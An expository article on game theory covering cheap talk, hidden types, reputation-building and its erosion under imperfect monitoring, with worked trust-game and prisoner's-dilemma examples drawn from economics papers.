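# Announcements of intent, reputation and cooperation among agents whose type is hidden

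## Announcements, hidden types and repeated games

People, firms and governments often announce what they intend to do when nothing forces them to follow through. For example, a company may promise its staff a bonus, or a contractor may promise careful work to an owner who cannot judge the wiring. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several agents choose, explains when a listener has reason to believe such announcements. This depends on what the speaker would gain by breaking its word and what the listener has learned about the speaker from earlier dealings.

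An *announcement* is a non-binding statement of the action an agent intends to take. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk when sending them does not itself change anyone's payoff, the number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. In *Cheap Talk*, a survey for economists, Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out that talk can still matter a great deal because listeners' responses to it change payoffs. Research on software now uses the same definition. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models announce their intended actions publicly and then choose their actions in private.

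Listeners usually do not know the *type* of agent they face, meaning the persistent, unobserved trait that determines how it behaves or what it wants. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, distinguish two types. An *honest type* chooses its announcements freely but does what it announced whenever it can, while an *opportunistic type* chooses both its announcements and its actions to serve its own payoff. They illustrate why "whenever it can" matters with Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, before losses in newly acquired foreign operations wiped out the surplus.

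An agent's *reputation* is the probability its partners assign to its being the honest type (or, in other models, a type committed to a particular action). Its *word-keeping record* is the history of whether each past announcement matched the action that followed. Partners infer the agent's reputation from this record.

### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

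| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium here is for both to defect, which earns each player 1, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

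In the second game, a seller chooses whether to supply high or low quality, and a buyer chooses whether to trust the seller. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs, listed with the seller's first, are those for rounds when the seller's costs are low in an example from Fudenberg and colleagues.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
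| Low quality | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

Low quality earns the seller one unit more than high quality, whether the buyer trusts or stays away. A buyer who realizes this stays away, and both get 0. If the seller could bind itself to high quality, and the buyer knew it, the buyer would trust and the seller would earn 1. This is the seller's *commitment payoff*, the most a player could secure by binding itself to one action if its partners believed it would take that action.

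If quality is high with probability q, trusting yields the buyer 2q − 3(1 − q), or 5q − 3. Staying away yields 0, so the buyer trusts when q is at least 0.6. This is the buyer's *trust threshold*, the lowest probability of cooperative action at which a partner is willing to cooperate. The threshold depends on the payoffs. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020, working-paper version) sets the buyer's loss at 2 instead of 3, which lowers the threshold to 0.5.

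The threshold applies to the seller's action, not its type. An opportunist may supply high quality for a while to protect its record, so a buyer who expects this can reasonably trust a seller whose honesty they seriously doubt.

### A single announcement

Suppose one player in the dilemma first announces that it will cooperate. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for such a message. It is *self-committing* if a speaker who expects to be believed then has a reason to carry it out. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. The promise to cooperate fails both tests. A speaker whose partner believes the promise still earns more by defecting, and a speaker who plans to defect wants the partner's cooperation just as much as one who plans to cooperate. The promise can change the listener's belief, but the listener does better by defecting whatever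 it believes. Even a listener who fully believed the promise would earn 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

Laboratory subjects behave much as this argument predicts. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play a prisoner's dilemma in which one member of each pair first marked an intended action on a slip of paper. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time. Only about one in ten of those senders then cooperated, and receivers cooperated about as rarely.

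In the trust game the argument fails at a different step. A buyer who believed a promise of high quality would act on it, because trusting would earn it 2 rather than 0. But once the buyer trusts, the seller earns 2 from low quality and only 1 from high quality. In a single round, then, the buyer has no reason to believe a promise from a seller it knows to be opportunistic. If the buyer assigned a probability of 0.6 or more to the honest type, a promise of high quality would be enough to win its trust, even with no later rounds. In the dilemma, by contrast, a player would defect in a single round even if it were certain that its partner was honest.

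### Why listeners can always ignore an announcement

If buyers ignore what sellers announce, sellers may as well say anything. Their announcements then carry no information, so buyers are right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and Farrell and Rabin stress that it exists in every game with cheap talk, even where nobody has a motive to lie. The listener takes whatever action is best given the *prior*, the belief it held before anyone spoke. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) states this formally.

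A related result in *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) covers games in which players observe some of each other's past behaviour. If players have a finite number of signals that do not directly affect payoffs, they can reproduce any perfect equilibrium of the game without talk (a stricter kind of equilibrium, robust to small mistakes) by sending every signal some of the time. Newcomers then have no unused signal to serve as a secret handshake.

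Theorists have tried to rule such outcomes out. The standard rules for discarding implausible equilibria in games with costly messages eliminate none when messages cost nothing. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes a criterion that picks the most persuasive equilibrium. The paper is mainly about costly messages, but it shows in a few examples that the criterion can also select among equilibria when messages are costless. Farrell and Rabin argue more directly that people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to think it. When the speaker has no motive to mislead, Farrell and Rabin find it absurd to suppose that the listener would treat plain English as meaningless.

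This is a sensible point about how people talk, but it helps less when the speaker has a motive to mislead. In the trust game, Fudenberg and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which no buyer ever trusts the seller, even though some sellers may be honest. Both honest and opportunistic sellers announce low quality and deliver it. If a seller announced high quality, the buyer would take it as a sign that the seller was an opportunist.

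### Coordination and Aumann's objection

Announcements help most when the players mainly need to settle on the same thing. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues who want to eat together and must choose among three good restaurants and a poor one. They get 3 each if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 each at the poor one, and nothing or worse if they miss each other. If one of them names a good restaurant, the message passes both tests. She wants him to believe it only if she is going there, and if he believes it, she does best by going. The announcement selects one of several equilibria without changing any payoff. Very little communication may be enough. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) studies coordination games in which players do not know each other's preferences, and in these games a single simultaneous message of 0 or 1 from each player suffices.

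The stag hunt is a harder case. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria, but hunting stag is risky. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag earns 9p on average and hunting rabbits earns 8p + 7(1 − p), so hunting stag is at least as good only if p is at least 7/8.

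The game theorist Robert Aumann used this game in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) to argue that an agreement to hunt stag conveys no information. A hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits earns 8 if the partner goes for the stag and 7 if not, and so would announce "stag" as readily as a sincere hunter. The announcement is therefore not self-signaling, although it is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner believes it does best to hunt stag.

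Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that Aumann's argument had force but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate in hunting the stag. Farrell had argued in an earlier article that it matters when the speaker makes her decision. If she has already decided when she speaks, Aumann's argument is compelling. If she decides afterwards, she knows that her partner has heard her and may well believe her, and a hunter who expects her partner to hunt the stag wants to hunt it too.

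Schlag and Vida (2015), in *Believing when Credible*, turned this intuition into a model in which the listener believes the speaker whenever truthful talk is consistent with equilibrium. Both hunters then choose the stag if the talk is about a future choice, but talk about a hidden choice already made carries no information. The model assumes that listeners are willing to believe the speaker, which Aumann questioned. It therefore shows that the reply is coherent, but not whether people behave that way.

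Charness tested this by having participants play ten rounds of stag hunt with changing, anonymous partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent a written message before choosing an action. Pairs reached the efficient outcome 16% of the time without messages and 86% of the time with them. In another set of sessions, the sender had to commit to an action before writing the message, and the figure fell to 38%. Groups in those sessions differed widely, with two of the six cooperating almost throughout and two hardly at all, and the difference from play without messages was not significant under the most conservative statistical test. The results therefore support Farrell's point about order, although a strictly logical player might see little difference between the two sequences.

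The size of the effect is less certain. In an earlier experiment that Charness discusses, both players sent messages at once. They announced the efficient action 81% of the time and took it 42% of the time, compared with 19% without communication. When Charness used the same payoffs but let only one player send a message, pairs reached the efficient outcome in 84% of cases. One-way messages may be easier to interpret than simultaneous ones, but the experiments also differed in their participants and message format, so the cause is not clear.

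### Repetition and the threat of punishment

In a *repeated game*, players face the same one-round game repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. It can represent patience or the probability that there will be a next round. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ).

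Take the dilemma, and let each player cooperate until someone defects and defect forever after. This is a *trigger strategy*. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which holds when δ is 0.5 or more. Nobody in this argument is honest, and nobody has announced anything. The threat of losing future cooperation does all the work.

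In the trust game, buyers are often *short-lived players*, who play once and consider only that round's payoff, while the seller is a *long-lived player*, who cares about many future rounds. Buyers who can see past quality may trust the seller until the first failure and never again. The seller then earns 1 in every round by keeping quality high, or 2 now and 0 afterwards by lowering it. The seller keeps quality high when 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which again requires δ of at least 0.5. Both calculations assume that partners see past actions correctly. Under *imperfect monitoring*, partners see only a noisy signal of what an agent did, so they will sometimes punish an agent that did nothing wrong.

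Repetition makes cooperation possible without making it certain. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated dilemma however patient the players are. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, states the general result for a long-lived player facing short-lived ones: with high enough δ, equilibria can support any feasible payoff above the lowest level to which its partners can hold it. (A small chance that the long-lived player is a committed type can overturn this result, and the theory of reputation starts from there.)

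Announcements might help players find a good equilibrium among the many available. Consider two players in the dilemma with δ = 0.75, each choosing between the trigger strategy and permanent defection. In average payoff per round, two trigger players get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player uses each strategy, the defector gets 2 and the trigger player gets 0.75. These payoffs have the same ranking as those of the stag hunt, so Aumann's objection applies here too. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output to raise prices. The proposer wants its rival to agree even if the proposer itself plans to cheat.

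How confident a player must be in the partner also depends on δ. In this pairing, the trigger strategy is worth trying if the partner will use it with probability at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This threshold is 0.2 at δ = 0.75 and 0.5 at δ = 0.6. At δ = 0.5 it is 1, so the strategy is not worth trying if the player has any doubt about the partner.

An experiment in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) fits this pattern, though it used groups of four and different payoffs. At δ = 0.75, letting participants chat before play raised cooperation from near zero to almost complete. At δ = 0.5, where cooperation was again only just an equilibrium, participants found it hard to coordinate even after chatting. Talk seems able to increase cooperation when incentives comfortably support it, but to do little when those incentives are marginal.

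### Learning from a record

When a partner's type is hidden, each kept or broken promise is evidence about it. Bayes' rule gives the exact weight of that evidence, and is easiest to use with odds. The odds of honesty are the probability that the agent is honest divided by the probability that it is not. After each observation,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation from an honest agent ÷ chance of it from an opportunist).

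Suppose buyers start with a probability of 0.1 that a seller is honest, which is odds of 1 to 9. The seller promises high quality in every round. An honest seller always keeps the promise, and an opportunist keeps it half the time. Each kept promise doubles the odds (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2), so five of them multiply the odds by 32, giving 32 to 9, a probability of 32/41, or about 0.78. One broken promise would reduce the odds to zero, because in this example an honest seller never breaks one.

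| Promises kept | Odds of honesty | Reputation | Chance of high quality next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The last column is the chance that the seller is honest plus half the chance that it is not. This crosses the threshold of 0.6 after two kept promises, so buyers begin to trust the seller while they still think it is probably an opportunist. Until then, an honest seller supplies high quality while buyers stay away, and loses 1 in each of the first two rounds. If it earns 1 in every later round, the early losses are worth bearing when δ is at least about 0.71.

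The result is sensitive to the assumption that opportunists keep their word half the time. If they kept it 80% of the time, five kept promises would raise the probability of honesty only from 0.1 to about 0.25. Buyers would learn much less about the seller's type, but they would have less to fear, since even an opportunist would deliver high quality in four rounds out of five. The example also assumes that both types promise high quality equally often. If opportunists promise it more often, hearing the promise should lower the buyer's estimate of the seller's honesty before the seller has delivered anything.

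## How trust is gained and lost when the type never changes

An opportunist that gains from trust will promise high quality as readily as an honest seller, because it loses nothing by promising. If both types always make the promise, hearing it doesn't change the probability that the seller is honest.

Deliveries are harder to copy than announcements. In the trust game, high quality costs the seller one unit in every round, so an opportunist will imitate an honest seller's deliveries only while the trust it expects later is worth more than that.

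But deliveries alone can mislead buyers if honest sellers sometimes announce low quality. Suppose an honest seller announces high quality in 70% of rounds and always delivers what it announced. An opportunist also announces high quality in 70% of rounds, and independently delivers high quality in 70%. A buyer who saw only the announcements or only the deliveries could not tell the two sellers apart. A buyer who saw both would find that deliveries always match announcements for the honest seller and match 58% of the time for the opportunist (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Each match multiplies the odds of honesty by 1/0.58, or about 1.72. Four matches in a row raise a reputation of 0.1 to about 0.5, and one mismatch reduces it to zero. A real opportunist is unlikely to act this randomly, but the example isolates what buyers learn from comparing announcements with deliveries.

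### Counting the rounds of distrust

The table of kept promises in the previous section assumed that opportunists keep their word half the time, but buyers rarely know how often they do. An opportunist considers what buyers will infer from its behaviour, and the game may have many equilibria. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) avoided having to work out the opportunist's equilibrium behaviour by asking how much it could earn by always acting as a committed seller would. The answer gives a lower bound on what it earns in any equilibrium.

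Suppose buyers in the trust game start out believing there is a 0.1 probability that the seller is a committed type, who supplies high quality in every round whatever happens. Otherwise the seller is an opportunist, who can use any strategy. An honest seller who promises high quality every time behaves like the committed type, but honest sellers who choose what to promise need separate treatment. Buyers see the quality supplied in every past round, including rounds when they did not buy.

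Since the committed type is certain to supply high quality, Bayes' rule takes a simple form after each round in which quality was high:

new reputation = old reputation ÷ the chance buyers had given to high quality.

Buyers stay away only when that chance, which covers both types, is below 0.6. Each time they stay away and then see high quality, the reputation therefore grows by a factor of more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

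| Rounds of distrust followed by high quality | Reputation afterwards, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.29 (impossible) |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a seller that always supplies high quality meets at most four rounds of distrust. These rounds need not be consecutive. In each round between them, the reputation is divided by a number no greater than 1, so it never falls. Manea proves that, in general, the number of rounds of distrust is at most ln(prior) ÷ ln(threshold), which here is 4.5.

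This count gives a floor for the seller's payoff. A seller that supplies high quality gets −1 when buyers stay away and 1 when they trust. The worst case puts all four bad rounds at the start, where discounting gives them the most weight. The average payoff per round, weighted by the discount factor, is then

−1 × (1 − δ⁴) + 1 × δ⁴ = 2δ⁴ − 1.

The floor is about 0.63 at δ = 0.95 and about 0.92 at δ = 0.99, against a commitment payoff of 1. No seller in equilibrium can gain by changing its strategy, so an opportunist must earn at least this much. The result adds no information about an impatient seller, with δ below about 0.84, because the floor is then negative and the seller can always get 0 by supplying low quality.

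In the earlier result for games without hidden types, a patient seller could get almost any payoff, including 0 from permanent distrust. Adding a 0.1 probability that the seller is one unusual type eliminates all the poor outcomes, and a much smaller probability is sufficient if the seller is patient enough.

| Prior probability of the committed type | Most rounds of distrust | Floor at δ = 0.95 | Floor at δ = 0.99 | Floor at δ = 0.999 |
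|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 13 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Dividing the prior by ten adds only four or five rounds of distrust, because the reputation grows by multiplication. Raising the trust threshold has a larger effect. If buyers needed a probability of 0.9 before they trusted, each surprise would multiply the reputation by as little as 1.11, and a prior of 0.1 would allow 21 rounds of distrust. With the seller's payoffs unchanged, the floor at δ = 0.99 would drop from 0.92 to 0.62.

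Distrust can last four rounds only because an opportunist may randomize. In the encyclopedia article *Reputation Effects*, Mailath (2007) works through the simpler case without randomization. If the opportunist plans to supply high quality until a particular round and then cheat, buyers trust the seller before that round and stay away in that round. Only the committed type would supply high quality at that point, so buyers trust a seller that does so from then on, and the distrust lasts just one round. An opportunist that randomizes sometimes supplies high quality too, so each high-quality delivery is weaker evidence of commitment.

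### What buyers come to believe

*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, points out that the argument shows buyers become convinced that quality will be high, but not necessarily that the seller is committed. Suppose the opportunist supplies high quality in every round because buyers would abandon it forever after one failure. Both types then act alike, so buyers learn nothing and the reputation stays at 0.1. Buyers still trust the seller from the first round, and the seller earns 1.

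The floor also does not imply that the opportunist behaves well. It could secure a payoff of 0.92 at δ = 0.99 by always supplying high quality, but it may have found a strategy with a higher payoff.

Wolitzky traces the idea of adding an unlikely type to a game to work published in 1982 by Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts, some of it about a chain store that faces a fixed number of possible competitors, one after another. Fighting a newcomer costs the store more than accommodating it. In the last market the store has no one left to deter, so it accommodates, and reasoning backwards from there implies that it accommodates in every market. It would be odd to keep expecting this after the store has fought the first 100 of 1,000 entrants. If there is a small chance that the store is a tough type that always fights, competitors instead stay out until the last few markets, and the number of those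 markets does not grow with the total.

However, the prediction depended on which type the theorists added. A small chance that the store always accommodates would change nothing. The counting argument is much less sensitive to this choice, because it only requires buyers to give some probability to the type that always supplies high quality. Buyers may also think any number of other types are possible, including sellers that alternate between high and low quality or turn bad after some date.

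### Where the count fails

The count assumes that buyers who stay away still find out what the seller would have supplied, which is often false. If customers never hire the contractor, nobody sees the wiring. A reputation of 0.1 can then stay at 0.1 forever, because buyers expect bad work from an opportunist and never see anything that would correct them. Levine and Fudenberg noted that their result needs changing when the players do not move at the same time, because partners may not observe enough to tell different strategies apart. In the contractor's case, the floor falls from nearly 1 to 0.

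The relationship must also last long enough for a reputation to form. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games in which a player's action can end play permanently, as when a successful attack on a currency forces out the central bank's leadership. If play is likely to end before partners stop distrusting the long-lived player, that player may never build a reputation, and its early losses are no longer a small part of its average payoff. A new seller that cannot survive four rounds without customers faces much the same problem.

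A further assumption is that buyers care about what the seller does, not who it is. Wolitzky gives the example of diners who want a cook who is both talented and hard-working. Months of visible effort will persuade them to expect effort, but not necessarily talent. Pei showed in 2020 that the floor can fail in such games. It still holds under certain conditions, roughly when the buyer has only two choices and more effort also signals more talent.

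### Friends, enemies and the timing of a lie

An opportunist that can profit from trust only by abusing it has to decide when to do so. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this decision with a sender who reports facts to a listener unsure of the sender's motives. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can check each report against events, much as a buyer checks a promise against a delivery. Sobel concluded that a sender can show its reliability only through its actions, that it benefits from building credibility through a period of accurate reports, and that in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that credibility.

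A small example shows how the stakes determine the timing. In each round, the listener wins the stake by acting on a true report and loses it by acting on a false one. An enemy sender's payoff is the reverse. A listener who ignores the report has to guess, which gives both the listener and an enemy sender an average payoff of 0. The stake is 1 in each of the first three rounds and 10 in the fourth. The sender values all rounds equally, and the listener starts with a probability of 0.6 that the sender is a friend.

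An enemy that lies in the first round gains 1, and the listener ignores it afterwards. If it tells the truth three times, it loses 3 but then gains 10 by lying in the last round, for a total of 7, so it waits until then to lie. The listener knows this and still does best to believe the final report, because acting on it has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

The listener has learned nothing from the three accurate reports here, because a friend and an enemy would both have made them. It enters the large round with the same belief, 0.6, that it began with. A clean record on small matters is poor evidence about large ones if an opportunist would also have kept it clean.

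The equilibrium is different when trust starts lower, for example at a prior of 0.3 with two rounds and stakes of 1 and 10. If an enemy always told the truth in the first round, the listener would enter the second still at 0.3 and ignore the report, so the enemy would have lost 1 for credibility it could not use. If an enemy always lied in the first round, a true report would prove friendship, and an enemy would then prefer to tell the truth and wait for the 10. In equilibrium it does each some of the time, so low initial trust makes some enemies reveal themselves while little is at stake. An enemy tells the truth in the first round with probability 3/7, and a true report therefore raises the reputation from 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.5 the listener is indifferent between acting on the second report and ignoring it, and it acts with probability 0.2. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to the enemy,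 the same as lying in the first round.

If the parties can choose the stakes, they can use this logic deliberately. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a game in which the listener has the hidden type. For instance, a manufacturer who knows the state of demand might advise a retailer on prices without knowing whether the retailer shares its aims. A biased retailer is tempted to set the price it prefers, but doing so exposes its bias and ends the useful advice. With two rounds left and a bias of 1 in the paper's payoff units, the retailer gives up the current stake if it follows the manufacturer's wishes now, and loses a quarter of the later stake if the advice ends. A biased retailer will therefore comply only if the later stake is at least four times the current one.

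Atakan and colleagues found that when the possible conflict is large and the initial reputation is poor enough, the stakes rise over time. The larger the conflict, the smaller the stakes at the start and the faster they grow. Exposing a biased partner at the outset is unattractive because it ends communication that benefits both sides. The result applies only to equilibria that are best for all the players and in which behaviour depends on the past through reputation alone. In some other equilibria, less information gets through.

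One weakness of starting small is that the largest temptation comes last. The biased retailer behaves well early on because a bigger prize is coming, and in the final round it no longer has a reason to do so.

The friendly sender in Sobel's example tells the truth, but *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that a friendly sender who cares about its reputation may not. Suppose the listener suspects that an adviser is biased towards one decision. An adviser who shares the listener's aims and has evidence for that decision may hide it to avoid looking biased. If the adviser cares enough about its reputation, it conveys no information at all. This can happen even when the adviser wants a good reputation only so that the listener will take its advice later.

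### When honest agents are sometimes wrong

In these examples one lie ends the sender's credibility, because a friend's reports are always accurate. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose own information is noisy. In the paper's financial market, an insider makes announcements and can profit by distorting them. Because honest insiders are sometimes wrong too, a false announcement does not prove dishonesty, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain of the dishonesty.

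Suppose an honest forecaster is right 80% of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but reverses its announcement half the time, so it is right 50% of the time. A wrong forecast multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and a right one by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A reputation of 0.5 falls to 0.29 after one wrong forecast, and two right ones bring it back to just over 0.5.

The opportunist's odds still shrink in the long run, by about 20% per forecast, because half its forecasts are wrong. It can slow this decline by lying less. If it reverses only one announcement in ten, it is right 74% of the time and its odds shrink by only about 1% per forecast. Rare lies are very hard to detect in a noisy record, but their effects accumulate.

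### Reputation with imperfect monitoring

Noise also complicates the counting argument, since a seller that always behaves well will sometimes look bad. Fudenberg and Levine dealt with this in a second paper in 1992. Mailath illustrates the problem with a restaurant whose customers see whether a meal was good but not how much effort went into it. Suppose a meal is good 90% of the time after high effort and 30% of the time after low effort. If customers expect an opportunist to make little effort, each good meal multiplies the odds that the restaurant is the committed type by 3, and each bad meal divides them by 7. A restaurant that always works hard serves one bad meal in ten, so these odds rise by a factor of about 2.2 per meal on average (3 to the power 0.9, divided by 7 to the power 0.1).

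The reputation no longer rises in every round, but it tends to rise strongly enough to support a similar lower bound on the restaurant's payoff. With probability as close to 1 as one likes, a restaurant that always works hard faces at most a fixed number K of rounds in which customers distrust it. K depends on the prior, how informative the meals are and the chosen probability, but not on the discount factor. For a patient enough restaurant, K bad rounds are therefore a small loss, and it can earn nearly its commitment payoff.

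The 1992 result also covers types that deliberately mix good and bad behaviour, which can be more profitable to imitate than types that always behave well. In the trust game, buyers would be just willing to trust a seller known to supply high quality at random in slightly more than 60% of rounds. That seller would earn an average of nearly 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 per round, compared with 1 from always supplying high quality.

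### How small deviations become nearly free

A reputation can bring high payoffs without lasting. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2002, final version 2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that reputations generally do not last under imperfect monitoring. Their example is a game in which each player has two actions. In Mailath's version, a firm chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses between a premium and a basic product.

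| | Premium | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm faces the same temptation as the seller in the trust game. Low effort always earns it one unit more than high effort, so it gets only 1 in a single round, compared with 2 if it could commit to high effort. The customer prefers the premium product if the probability of high effort is at least 0.5.

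Customers see only a good or bad signal of effort. As in the restaurant example, the signal is good 90% of the time after high effort and 30% of the time after low effort. First suppose that customers know the firm is an opportunist. The threat of losing premium sales can still make it work hard, but the punishments reduce its payoff even when it does. Low effort saves the firm 1 and makes a bad signal 60 percentage points more likely, so each bad signal must cost it at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A hard-working firm gets a bad signal in a tenth of rounds, so it loses about 0.17 per round to undeserved punishment. The highest average payoff in any equilibrium is therefore about 1.83, however patient the firm is.

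Suppose customers think there is a small probability that the firm is a committed type, one that always makes high effort. By the 1992 result, a sufficiently patient firm then earns close to 2 in every equilibrium, which is more than it could earn if customers knew its type.

An opportunistic firm has more reason to cheat as customers come to expect good behaviour. A bad signal damages its reputation more when customers think an opportunist was more likely to choose low effort in that round.

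| Chance of low effort that customers expect from an opportunist | Reputation after a good signal | Reputation after a bad signal | Average reputation lost by choosing low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.004 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The last column is 0.6 times the gap between the two reputations, because low effort raises the probability of a bad signal by 0.6. When customers think that both types will almost certainly work hard, they attribute a bad signal to bad luck. Low effort then barely lowers the firm's expected reputation and still earns it one unit.

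To test whether the bottom row could be an equilibrium, we assume for now that behaviour depends on the past only through the firm's reputation. If customers were sure that an opportunist would work hard in this round, no signal could change their beliefs or affect what happened next. The opportunist would then gain by choosing low effort, so the customers would be wrong. In any equilibrium under this assumption, the opportunist must therefore choose low effort with some probability in every round. This makes its signals slightly worse than a committed firm's, and over enough rounds customers notice the difference.

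Cripps and colleagues extended this to all equilibria, including ones with elaborate punishments. Their argument is roughly a proof by contradiction. Suppose the firm is an opportunist and customers remain uncertain about this forever. That is possible only if the two types generate the same signals in the long run, so the opportunist must behave, on average, like the committed type. Customers must then treat it as they would treat the committed type and buy the premium product. But if customers buy the premium product regardless, the firm does better with low effort, so it would stop behaving like the committed type. The probability that customers assign to the committed type must therefore fall towards zero.

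The full proof is longer, partly because the firm may not know what customers believe and so may not know when it can cheat with little loss. For this harder case, Cripps and colleagues had to assume that the committed type does not randomize.

The theorem requires signals noisy enough that any signal can follow any action, but informative enough to distinguish the actions over time. If customers saw effort directly, the result would fail, because the threat of permanent punishment could keep the firm working hard forever.

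A reputation can also last if it is for behaviour that the opportunist would be willing to keep up. In the example, customers are indifferent between the two products when the firm works hard exactly half the time. They can then buy the premium product just enough more often after a good signal than after a bad one to make the firm indifferent between working hard and not. At δ = 0.95 the required difference is about 88 percentage points. A committed type that mixed in this way and an opportunist that copied it could remain indistinguishable indefinitely.

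### High average payoffs and eventual exposure

Customers eventually learn the truth about an opportunist, yet a patient opportunist earns nearly its commitment payoff or more. Both results can hold because the first concerns the long run, while the payoff is an average calculated at the start, which gives most of its weight to early rounds. Suppose a firm with δ = 0.99 earned 2 in each of the first 500 rounds, then 1 in every later round because customers had found it out. Its average would be about 1.99, because the rounds after the 500th together carry less than 1% of the weight.

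With δ = 0.999 the same history would be worth only about 1.39. To get back to 1.99 at the same per-round payoffs, the good period would have to last about 5,000 rounds. A more patient firm is willing to protect its reputation for longer, so it is exposed later, but at any given level of patience it is still exposed eventually.

The firm loses its reputation by acting in its own interest. Mailath notes that if it worked hard in every round, customers would keep buying the premium product. But it does better by occasionally choosing low effort and collecting 3 instead of 2. Because it keeps doing this, customers eventually learn its type.

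Exposure can be very slow. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) models an informed player who gradually uses up its informational advantage under imperfect monitoring, and finds that the expected time until the truth is fully known is infinite. Near-certainty is a less demanding standard. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in a later paper, which Mailath summarizes, that for a given game there is a date after which customers are very probably almost certain of the hidden type, whichever equilibrium the players are in.

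The long run may matter more to customers than to the firm. Customers who arrive after exposure deal with a firm whose type everyone knows, and the firm's payoff from then on is at most 1.83 and may be as low as 1. An observer who does not know how long a relationship has lasted cannot assume it is still in its early, trusting phase.

Yet reputations do seem to matter even in very long relationships. Cripps and colleagues suggested that a model of lasting reputation needs a way to renew uncertainty about types, such as a chance that the type itself changes. Short memories can also renew it. Wolitzky describes a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which the long-lived player's type is fixed but its partners see only a limited number of past rounds. After an abuse of trust, partners are wary at first and grow more trusting with each round that passes without another. Once they can no longer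 see the abuse, an opportunistic long-lived player exploits them as fully as it can, and the cycle starts again.

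## A reputation for keeping one's word

A seller can win trust by imitating a type that supplies high quality in every round, but if its costs change, high quality may sometimes cost more than the buyer's trust is worth. A seller known for keeping its word can instead promise high quality when that is cheap, announce low quality when it isn't, and protect its reputation by delivering whatever it announced. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out when a patient seller can rely on this kind of reputation. Oddly, one of their conditions is that each action must sometimes be the only one the seller can take.

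### The order of moves

Each round of their model has four steps.

1. The seller privately learns its costs for the round and gets some information about which actions will be possible.
2. It announces the action it intends to take.
3. It learns exactly which actions are possible. The seller and the buyer then act at the same time.
4. Later buyers learn whether the seller's action matched its announcement, and nothing else about the round.

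A new buyer therefore sees only the current announcement and a record of whether the seller kept its word in each past round, for example "kept, kept, broken, kept". The buyer doesn't know what the seller promised in those rounds, what it delivered, what its costs were, or whether it could have kept the promise it broke.

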